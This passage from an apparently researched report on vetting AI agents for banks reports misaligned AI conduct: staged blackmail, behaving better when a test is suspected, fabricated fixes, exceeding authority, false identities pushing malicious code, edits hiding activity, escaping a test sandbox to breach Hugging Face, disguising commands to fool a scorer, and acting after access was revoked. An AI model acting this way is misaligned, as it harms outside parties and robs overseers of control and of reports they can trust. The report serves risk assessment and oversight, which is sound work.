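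Even a clean result on a brand-new test does not rule out misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that n runs in a row are clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance equal to 5 per cent, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is very close to 3/n.

| Clean runs | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures this would allow in a million such decisions |
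|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 139,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 29,500 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 14,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The ten models with no covert sabotage had 200 clean runs between them, which limits their average sabotage rate to 1.5 per cent. But a bank that uses one of these models is exposed to that model's own rate, which could be as high as 14 per cent because the model had only 20 runs.

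The last column gives an upper limit, not a forecast, and it assumes that each of the million decisions is as likely to trigger a failure as the test scenario was. If only one loan decision in a thousand resembles that scenario, the limit after 3,000 clean runs falls from 1,000 failures per million decisions to about one. That lower figure depends on how often such decisions arise, which has to be learned from the bank and its procedures because no test of the model can measure it.

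The runs must also be independent. Repeated runs of one scenario are independent evidence only about that scenario, so a supplier that runs three scenarios a thousand times each learns a lot about those three situations but little about others. In the label experiment, each rate came from 90 calls on 18 transcripts. A judge with no errors in 90 unrelated cases would have an upper bound of about 3 per cent on its error rate. If its answers depended entirely on the transcript, the 90 calls would amount to 18 cases, and the bound would be 15 per cent.

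### When the model recognises the test

All of these bounds assume that a model behaves in use as it does under test, which may not hold if the model can tell when it is being tested (evaluation awareness). In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or in real use before it acted. In 500 samples, the model concluded that it was in a test 64.8 per cent of the time, and blackmailed Kyle in 6.5 per cent of those cases. It concluded that the situation was real 21.4 per cent of the time, and blackmailed him in 55.1 per cent of those cases.

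Pooling these two groups would give a blackmail rate of about 19 per cent. A bank that relied on this figure would expect only about a third as much blackmail as the model committed when it took the situation to be real. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its behaviour, so the two groups may differ for some other reason.

Researchers at Anthropic later tested the effect of test recognition without relying on what the model writes. They identified patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent recognition of a test, and suppressed them. Lynch and colleagues report that the model's blackmail rate in the original scenario then rose from 0 to about 7 per cent. The suppression may have disturbed other parts of the model too, so 7 per cent is not a reliable estimate of behaviour in real use. The rise does suggest that the original rate was 0 partly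 because the model recognised the test.

Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Then only about 300 of 3,000 clean runs show how it acts when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper bound on its misbehaviour rate in those situations rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If it recognises every test, the clean runs place no limit on its misbehaviour rate elsewhere, however many the supplier adds. The tester doesn't know which case applies, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

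Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that it might be in an evaluation, more often than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. One possible explanation is that a model plays the villain when it takes a scenario for fiction, in which case the test would overstate the danger. There were too few runs to tell whether awareness made any difference.

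Some researchers doubt that models have such awareness. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model which can tell test transcripts from ordinary ones has shown only that it can sort texts, not that it knows anything about its own situation. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for situational awareness, the broader ability to use knowledge of oneself and one's circumstances, as "weakly implausible", partly because the most careful study they reviewed found against it. However, those studies cover older models. The bound also fails if a model behaves differently in tests for any reason, including a crude association between tidy fictional emails and good conduct.

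### Questions for the supplier

Suppose the bank's supplier reports that the loan system misled nobody in 3,000 runs. Before the committee gives the system more authority on that basis, it should ask the following questions.

- **What counted as misleading?** A judge that checks only for false figures would have passed the report with the "under restructuring" category.
- **What did the system stand to gain?** If nothing in the runs depended on the committee's opinion, the test measured carelessness.
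- **How many different situations lay behind the 3,000 runs, and how close are they to the bank's own?** The relevant ones include rising defaults, a manager who wants good news and an approaching renewal date.
- **Had anyone used these scenarios to train the system or to choose between versions of it?** If so, the bank needs results from scenarios that the developer had never seen.
- **Did the testers use the version, instructions, tools and permissions that the bank will use?** A small addition to the prompt was enough to take Llama 4 Maverick from no blackmail to 12 per cent.
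- **Which runs did the testers leave out?** Refusals, crashes and answers that broke off early can hide failures.
- **Who or what judged the transcripts, and may the bank read them?** A reviewer who knows lending may spot an evasion that a general-purpose judge would miss.
- **How did the testers check for evaluation awareness?** Searching the model's reasoning for the word "test" is a weak check. A comparison with records of the system's ordinary work is better, provided somebody verifies those records independently.
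- **Which result would have led the supplier to hold the system back?** If nobody fixed a threshold beforehand, the supplier could have explained away almost any number of failures.

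## What AI agents have done on real systems

AI agents have misbehaved on real systems as well as in staged tests. Researchers design the situation in a staged test and count every run, but on real systems usually nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were for each bad one. Some of the most serious cases combine the two, because agents that were being tested reached the live internet and acted against real people and companies.

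An operator who hears of such a case needs to know whether the agent misled people, exceeded its authority, protected its own operation or simply malfunctioned. Some cases combine several of these failures.

### Nearly 700 reports from users

The largest collection of incidents comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts in which users showed an AI system misbehaving. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but their total also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be misaligned without being covert.

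The researchers collected 3.39 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, discarded the clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 read those posts and their screenshots and scored them on a scale up to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more. After merging duplicates, the researchers counted 698 separate incidents.

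A post scores 5 when it contains clear evidence and scheming-related behaviour is a more likely explanation than an ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, only one scored 8, and none scored 9.

To check the judge, two experts scored 52 posts by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and the judge agreed with their joint scores at 0.77. The judge scores a post about as well as an expert does. Neither the judge nor an expert can tell what the user cropped out of a screenshot, or whether the user faked it. Some posts concern Claude models, and 52 posts are too few to show whether a Claude judge scores those differently.

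These examples from the study show how varied the incidents are.

| Kind of failure | What users reported |
|---|---|
| Misleading people | A coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard, then invented data to make the repair look real |
| Exceeding authority | An agent with the job of creating a demonstration account gave it a paid subscription by writing directly to the live database |
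| Protecting its own operation (the nearest case) | An agent kept posting on the chat service Discord through another agent's account after its operator had revoked its access |
| Probable malfunction | A coding tool misread an instruction to clear a cache and deleted a whole drive, including years of photographs and client work |

Most of the harm was small or easy to repair. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that poor understanding of instructions may explain the more severe cases better than scheming. In one of these, Claude Code deleted the infrastructure of a live service that held two and a half years of student submissions. If Claude Code misunderstood its instructions, testing it for honesty would not have prevented the deletion.

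### How much of the fivefold rise is real

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. More discussion of misbehaving AI explains part of this rise. Posts that passed the first screening, whether or not they contained good evidence, increased by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general increased by a factor of 1.3. If attention alone had driven the rise, incidents should also have increased by a factor of about 1.7, so a factor of roughly 2.9 (4.9 divided by 1.7) remains unexplained.

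Models may have misbehaved more often per task, but people may also have given agents more work or become better at documenting what went wrong. Several widely used agent tools, including the open-source framework OpenClaw, came out during those months. If agents performed 2.9 times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, the failure rate per task would not have changed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues have no figure for the number of tasks and say that their method cannot measure changes in how prone models are to misbehave.

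A bank should take the rise in incidents seriously even if it comes entirely from growth in use, because a bank that gives agents three times as much work can expect about three times as many incidents. But the rise is weak evidence about whether newer models are less trustworthy than older ones.

The totals are probably too low. Many employees may not publish transcripts of their work, and X attracts technologists more than nurses or benefits officers. The collection also misses deceptions that succeeded, because users who believe a false report have no reason to post about it.

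### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The incident that scored 8 involved matplotlib, a charting software library downloaded about 130 million times a month. An AI agent proposed a change to the library's code, which Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Shambaugh reported the episode on his own blog.

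The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which were not designed to produce such an attack. This suggests that the agent chose the tactic itself, although outsiders have only the owner's word that the released instructions are complete. The agent could propose code and publish text, but nobody had authorised it to pressure someone who refused its work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues count the harm to Shambaugh as real, and note that if the attack had succeeded, it would have weakened human control over widely used software.

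This was mainly a case of exceeding authority. The attack was public, and the agent's apparent aim was to get its code accepted. A loan system would do something similar if it responded to an officer's refusal by complaining to her manager that she was biased.

### False identities on the live internet

Another agent tried to get past a maintainer by deception. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) describes what happened when the institute tested how well seven models could break into simulated networks. The institute gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

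In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

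This counts as deception here because the agent presented invented people as real supporters of its code. According to Scientific American, AISI called it the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

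Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The 21 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

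The agent was trying to solve the challenge AISI had set. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to believe that no permitted solution existed, which may have pushed it towards forbidden ones. But it also broke the rules in runs where it had the instructions it needed to succeed, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation.

AISI can't say how far the agent believed the people it contacted were part of a fictional test. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found the same confusion in ordinary use, in transcripts where Google's Gemini treated a real user's request as a test and adjusted its answer. A model that mistakes real people for part of a test may be less careful with them.

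AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. They found the transfers through general network monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. On the day AISI published its account, a second testing firm reported further cases. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), some of the attempts in these two sets of disclosures compromised outside systems.

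### The attack on Hugging Face

Earlier that July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found the attack first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on 16 July the company announced it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

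According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a specified flaw. They could install software from an internal store, but OpenAI had tried to block their internet access. It had also switched off the safeguards used in its public products. The agents used the software store to exchange messages, then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, which helped them break into Hugging Face's own systems.

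The agents ran their own code on 41 of the worker systems that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained internal credentials and some private data, and copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice what its agents were doing. Agents had begun leaving notes for one another in May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of the software store. OpenAI closed that route and resumed testing two days later, before its incident-response leaders had understood what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging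 Face had shut them out.

### What seemed to drive the attack

The best evidence on motive is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

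Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the secret code that would prove success, but under their instructions it counted only if they obtained it through the specified flaw. After reading a published paper about the test, they concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

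Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, 89 cited solutions or other agents' records, and 21 cited helping their peers. When METR had each agent's main motive classified, it was the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

The agents were trying to evade a check that OpenAI had never set up. They could have submitted the calculated code and passed. How an agent expects people to judge it can therefore matter as much as how they actually would. For example, a loan system might hide defaults because it expects a committee to judge them harshly, even if the committee would have excused them.

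The attack was not an accident, even though a Hugging Face employee who helped to reconstruct it said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). METR found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the target server. A few held back on ethical grounds, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part.

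Some agents also worked on deceiving the automated scorer by developing a way to run one command while their record showed another. About 7 per cent of the records contained such substitutions. METR saw only small trials, and the reasoning it read was about fooling the scorer rather than people. But people rely on the same records to find out what an agent did.

METR's figures are less certain than they look. The investigators had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it was deliberately deceiving them. They also did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. The broad finding is better supported than the percentages, because the agents' messages show large projects devoted to the scorer before the attack began.

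METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception, which suggests that concealment is common among the incidents that companies and testers choose to describe. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its records, so routine monitoring could have caught every case, but the substitutions in the Hugging Face case are a reason not to count on that in future. The catalogue can't be used to rank developers, because 21 of its cases come from Anthropic's own publications and a company that published less would appear less often.

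### How many cases show self-preservation

None of these incidents clearly shows an agent protecting itself for a reason separate from its task. The matplotlib agent was trying to get its code accepted, Mythos 5 to solve a challenge, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face to pass a test. Among their 698 incidents, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no explicit attempt by an agent to preserve its own goals.

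Three cases are borderline. The agent that returned to Discord through another account kept a role that its operator had withdrawn, which fits the definition of self-preservation, but a single post isn't enough to tell whether it was trying to keep the role or just continuing its work. Another agent recommended a system design that kept it in charge of the other components, and called this a "control bias" when the user challenged it. That resembles a loan system recommending its own renewal, but the agent may simply have agreed with the accusation. A third kept deleting a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. It stayed active against the user's wishes, but persistence with the task explains this just as well.

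The Hugging Face records contain evidence against a survival instinct. METR found that some agents volunteered for experiments likely to wreck their own runs so that other agents could learn how to cheat the scorer. Some hesitated, and others urged them to go ahead. An agent that valued its own continuation above all else would have refused. But Omohundro's argument does not depend on a survival instinct, and a group that sacrifices individual members might still resist an attempt to stop all of them.

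The incidents support Russell's claim, in his dispute with LeCun, that a system can override people's wishes merely because those wishes obstruct its goal. LeCun could reply that the two most elaborate cases occurred after testers had removed the usual safeguards, and that he would expect such behavior from a badly designed system. The reports from X are harder for him to dismiss because they involve products in ordinary use, but most of those failures were minor.

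### The distance from credit, care and benefits

The evidence from these incidents comes mostly from software work and security tests, where agents have broad access and leave records that outsiders can examine. None of the agents was making an authorised decision about credit, care or benefits, so we can't use these incidents to estimate a failure rate for lending or medicine. The shortage of reports from those fields doesn't show that agents are safe there, because many transcripts are confidential.

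The case closest to a financial decision involved an agent that controlled the reserves of a cryptocurrency token. A user asked for 4 SOL, a small sum in another cryptocurrency, and manipulated the agent into sending 5.2 per cent of the token's total supply, worth about $270,000. The token's price fell by 60 per cent. Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute the loss to the agent's access to money and its poor resistance to manipulation, and note that the loss required no strategic scheming. The cryptocurrency agent could make the payment itself, whereas Mythos 5 failed to get its code approved, even after inventing several people, because a maintainer had to agree.

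A bank that wants to know how its loan system will behave should also test it with a target it cannot honestly reach, which recreates the conditions that preceded the more elaborate cases. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage models to break rules. Suppose a bank tells the system to approve 500 loans a week and keep defaults below 2 per cent, and a recession makes this impossible. An honest system would report that it can't meet the target, but this one might instead reclassify bad loans, as in the "under restructuring" example.

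## Estimating how harm grows with authority

A bank can learn from tests and incidents how its loan system might fail. How much harm a failure does depends largely on how much authority the bank has given the system. A loan officer who assesses every application herself will stop many bad approvals, but a system that releases the money by itself may repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. A short calculation lets the committee compare these arrangements. All the bank's figures below are illustrative.

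### A formula with four terms

The harm to expect from a system in a year is

expected harm = N × p × u × L

where N is the number of decisions, p is the chance that the system misdirects any one of them, u is the chance that nobody catches a misdirected decision in time, and L is the loss when nobody does. A decision is misdirected if it serves something other than the bank's intentions, whether because of misalignment, manipulation by an outsider or an ordinary malfunction. Tests of propensity are attempts to estimate part of p. Authority mainly affects N, u and L.

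| | Narrow authority | Wide authority | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year (N) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times |
| Chance of misdirection (p) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | none |
| Chance that nobody catches it (u) | 10% | 40% | 4 times |
| Misdirected decisions that get through | 1 | 40 | 40 times |
| Loss from each (L) | $2,000 | $10,000 | 5 times |
| Expected harm | $2,000 | $400,000 | 200 times |

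Harm rises 200-fold even though the system is as honest as before. A committee that approved the higher volume, the lighter review and the larger loans at three separate meetings might never multiply their effects together.

Harm depends on the share of cases that reviewers miss, so the effect of a change in the catch rate is easy to misjudge. If the catch rate falls by a third, from 90 to 60 per cent, the share missed quadruples, from 10 to 40 per cent. Raising the catch rate from 90 to 99 per cent cuts harm by 90 per cent, while raising it from 60 to 69 per cent cuts harm by less than a quarter.

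Wide authority still looks profitable on these averages, but nobody has verified the value of p. If each automated decision saves the bank $1 in staff time, the bank saves $10 million a year and loses $400,000. Some 300,000 independent clean test runs would be needed to support a rate of 1 in 100,000. After 3,000 clean runs, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, and wide authority would then cost the bank $40 million a year.

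The table also makes a generous assumption by holding p constant. Wider authority often comes with longer-term goals and more tools, which give a system more reason to resist interruption and more ways to misdirect a decision. Some permissions also raise u. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that a system with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without its overseer's knowledge.

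### When the system can choose its cases

Each decision has its own p, u and L, and the expected harm is the sum of p × u × L over all decisions. Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if failures are unrelated to the size of a case and how closely it is checked. If the system misdirects high-loss decisions more often than others, the expected harm can be far larger than the estimate from averages.

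Suppose that 99.9 per cent of the bank's cases carry a possible loss of $1,000 and the other 0.1 per cent carry $1 million. The average is about $2,000, so ten random failures that nobody catches cost about $20,000 on average. In 99 out of 100 such batches, all ten failures fall on small cases and cost just $10,000 in total. But a million decisions include 1,000 large cases, and a system that picks its ten failures from those costs the bank $10 million, 500 times the average for ten random failures.

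A system can make such a choice without aiming to harm anyone. The loan system that hid its worst loans picked the ones most likely to prevent its renewal. A manipulator can also make the choice, as the user who tricked the cryptocurrency agent did. Even an honest model may make more mistakes on large loans if its training data included few of them.

A deceptive system could also choose to fail in the cases that people check least. A 90 per cent catch rate might mean that reviewers catch every failure in nine files out of ten and never open the tenth. A random failure then has a 10 per cent chance of getting through, but a system that knows which files reviewers skip can get every failure through.

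The figure of 500 is a ceiling because it assumes that the system recognises the large cases and always picks them. Closer checks on large cases reduce the advantage. Reviewers would remove it only if they missed failures in $1 million cases a thousandth as often as in $1,000 cases, because each one costs 1,000 times as much. If they missed 40 per cent of the small failures, they could miss only 1 in 2,500 of the large ones.

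Under wide authority, where every loss is five times larger, 40 uncaught failures on the largest cases would cost $200 million, and the $10 million saved in staff time would no longer cover the losses. A bank that relies on the average loss is therefore assuming, often without noticing, that its system will not deceive it.

### Fifty banks with the same model

A bank can estimate all four terms correctly for itself and still miss a danger it shares with other banks. Suppose 50 banks each face a 1 per cent chance that their loan system fails in a given year. In one case, the banks use separate systems that fail independently. In the other, they all use the same model, so a fault in it affects all 50 at once.

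| In a given year | 50 separate systems | 50 banks with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 39.5% | 1% |
| Chance of five or more | about 1 in 7,000 | 1% |
| Chance that all 50 fail | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 1% |

The expected number of failures is the same either way, but with a shared model most years have none. A regulator who counted only the years in which something went wrong would prefer the shared model.

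However, the same number of failures does more harm when they happen together. If one bank's system fails, its customers can borrow elsewhere and other banks can lend it staff, but neither is possible if all 50 fail at once. Suppose the total loss grows with the square of the number of banks failing together, so that one failure causes a loss of 1 unit, two cause 4 and fifty cause 2,500. The expected loss is then about 0.75 units a year with separate systems and 25 with the shared model, or 34 times as much. To match the expected loss from separate systems, the shared model would need a yearly failure chance of about 0.03 per cent.

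Real systems fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For two related models from Meta, the rate was 97 per cent on one set of questions. In the largest comparison, of 349 models, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, so banks that each buy the best model available may have similar faults even if they use different suppliers.

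Those figures cover only which mistake two models make when both are wrong, and do not measure the chance that 50 loan systems fail in the same week. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents built on the same base model may fail together, but adds that evidence of this from systems in use is still limited.

How each bank adapts the model matters too. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, examined whether the same people lose out with every decision-maker. Shared training data reliably made this more common, but a shared base model had mixed effects, which depended on the method of adaptation. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse one good applicant in ten. All five would refuse the same good applicant only once in 100,000 cases if their mistakes were independent, but once in ten if they all made the same mistakes.

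A shared system may also do harm without any sudden fault. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows mathematically that decisions can become worse overall when everyone relies on the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate case by case, because everyone overlooks the same promising entrepreneurs or job candidates. The result holds only under certain conditions, but these occur in many standard models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm raises the risk of systematically excluding people, and argues that concerns about people's control over their own prospects count partly for sharing and partly against it. On either view, the banks' systems could still fail simultaneously if they have a common fault.

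Shared errors can also weaken a bank's checks. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of bad decisions and their errors are independent, together they miss 1 per cent. But if the second misses 80 per cent of what the first missed, together they miss 8 per cent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of an AI judge of a different type, even when allowed more computing effort. The comparison covered only two judges of that type, so the pattern may not be general, but a bank would need to test how often two AI checkers miss the same cases before multiplying their miss rates.

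### Cascades and the cost of stopping

In a cascade, one failure causes the next. Suppose one bank's loan system overvalues houses in a town. Other lenders' systems, even if they have no faults of their own, use its loans as evidence of what the houses are worth and lend more. Prices rise, which makes the first system's valuations look correct.

If each failure sets off r further failures on average, a single failure leads to 1/(1 − r) failures in total, as long as r is below 1. With r at 0.5 the total is 2, and with r at 0.9 it is 10. At 1 or above, a cascade can keep growing until it runs out of systems to affect or someone breaks the links between them. A modest increase in how much systems rely on one another can therefore multiply the damage. Stix and colleagues say such escalation is more likely in settings that are highly complex and leave little time to respond.

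Cascades can also build up slowly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how many small disruptions can weaken a society's resilience until a single event causes a catastrophe. That event may be no worse than earlier ones that did little damage, so an investigator who looked only at it would underestimate the problem.

The cost of a failure also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a fault in the loan system costs the bank $100,000 a day. A bank that has kept its loan officers needs two days to return to manual lending, and loses $200,000. Another bank let its officers go and needs 60 days to hire and train new ones. If it switches the system off at once, it forgoes $300,000 a day in lending income, or $18 million in all. If it leaves the faulty system running until the new staff are ready, it loses $6 million. It therefore leaves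 the system running, even though it knows about the fault.

The bank has lost control passively, by handing over decisions that it can no longer take back without unacceptable losses. The system did not deceive anyone or resist being stopped. Because stopping a system does more damage as an organization depends on it more, the system may become hardest to interrupt when it handles the most money.

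Some losses are permanent as soon as they occur. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit organisations, says that how strong failure detection must be depends on the stakes of an agent's actions, how reversible they are, and the agent's affordances, meaning what it is able to do. It counts money transfers and deleted records among the irreversible outcomes. A bank that finds a mistaken transfer a week later may be unable to recover the money, even if it has an accurate record of the loss.

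### A scale for the worst losses

The losses in the bank's examples are in the millions of dollars. Stix and colleagues propose classifying losses on a national or global scale by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both preventing the system from doing more damage and halting the process it has already started. Interrupting the harm doesn't require undoing the damage already done.

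| Degree | What it covers | Economic loss | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | Between the two limits | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | About $550 trillion | 4 |

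The scenarios come from a review of 130 works on AI risk. It found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. Four of those describe human extinction, and the other eight include pandemics, infrastructure failures and a war. Planners can hardly prepare for outcomes described as vaguely as the other 28, though the lack of detail does not show that those outcomes are impossible.

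The lower limit comes from an American government assessment of national risks, which set $1 billion as the threshold for a cyberattack on data. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They plot losses on a logarithmic scale from 0 for $1 to 100 for $550 trillion. On this scale, the bank's $10 million loss scores 47, the lower limit scores 62, and the smallest loss among the 12 scenarios, $30 billion, scores 71. That $30 billion loss is about 20 times the lower limit but only 9 points higher, so large differences in loss look small on the graph.

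A more serious weakness is that both coordinates come from the same economic estimate. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph cannot show whether severe events also tend to be persistent. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider the two measures nearly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted. They list cases where the measures diverge as a subject for further research.

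In a bank, severity and persistence can easily diverge. If a system sends $5 million to the wrong account and staff shut it down within a minute, the loss is severe but persistence is low. A system that slightly underprices a class of loans for ten years, while staff build budgets and other models on its figures, may do little harm in any one month but be very hard to remove. A limit on single payments would help with the first system but not the second.

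The dollar limits are also set at the scale of a country. A loss small enough to count as a deviation could equal all of a small bank's capital, or everything a family has if it wrongly loses its benefits. Someone deciding about one system has to set limits that match what the people affected can bear.

Incidents can matter even when they cause no loss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three recent incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of its own loss-of-control scale. In one, a Claude agent tried to deceive people during AISI's tests, which hardly counts as an economic loss. The Institute stresses that the agents broke through boundaries and acted against real systems without authorisation. A near miss of this kind is weak evidence about L but useful evidence about p and u. Stix and colleagues likewise suggest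 that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

### From a small risk to an eventual certainty

Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic competition to push people into granting AI systems more and more authority. This would leave society in what they call a "state of vulnerability", where a highly capable system has, or could obtain, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause loss of control as soon as something triggers it. People could create this state by putting such a system in charge of something critical, or the system could create it by getting around the limits on its access.

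The trigger may be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, a failure with no misaligned aim behind it. They argue that pure malfunctions could happen even if researchers completely solved misalignment. Because nobody can guarantee a zero chance of a trigger, they conclude that a society in a state of vulnerability would very probably suffer loss of control eventually.

If the yearly chance of harm stays at 1 per cent, the chance of it happening at least once reaches 63 per cent over a century and keeps rising towards certainty. But if the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total chance across all future years never exceeds 2 per cent. A small yearly risk therefore becomes an eventual certainty only if people and institutions fail to improve safeguards fast enough, and a risk above zero doesn't show that they will fail.

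Stix and colleagues give no probabilities and describe this part of their work as theoretical. They also accept that testing, monitoring and emergency plans might prevent the outcome indefinitely. They think this would be difficult because every new permission or change of use alters the risk, so earlier reassurance may no longer apply. A bank has the same problem on a smaller scale each time its supplier updates the model.

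### Whether controls keep pace with authority

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, names three conditions for a severe loss of control. AI systems must be able to undermine human control and have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. It adds that competition may lead companies to cut back on safeguards that take time or money. On this view, a propensity too small to matter in an adviser can become catastrophic in a system with wide authority, because N, u and L all rise together.

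The report does not necessarily represent Bengio's own opinion, and it records wide disagreement among experts about how likely such an outcome is. In February 2026 it concluded that AI systems lacked the capabilities to bring one about. The attack on Hugging Face five months later showed more coordination than that conclusion might suggest, but Hugging Face shut the agents out. The technical solution Bengio now hopes for would reduce p, although according to Apollo's argument, pure malfunctions would keep it above zero.

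The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect wide authority to arrive much more slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as insurance and criminal risk, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They attribute much of this delay to safety. Complex models can fail in use in ways that testing did not reveal, as one hospital tool for predicting sepsis did, and regulators restrict them. In the formula, this keeps N small where L is large.

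Adoption figures do not measure how much authority AI systems have. According to Bengio and colleagues, the share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30 per cent in December 2024 to 46 per cent by the middle of 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such figures by looking at how much people use the technology. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Both measures miss differences in authority. A clerk who uses a chatbot to tidy her letters counts as a user, while an unsupervised agent that makes payments all night may add nothing to the total of working hours.

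If controls did not improve in the meantime, slow adoption would only postpone the problem, so Narayanan and Kapoor's main disagreement with Bengio and Apollo is about u. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. They cite the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part. Regulators then introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers. The example supports their case for failures that a society can survive and learn from, but it is less reassuring about failures that are hard to interrupt, because the curbs came after the crash.

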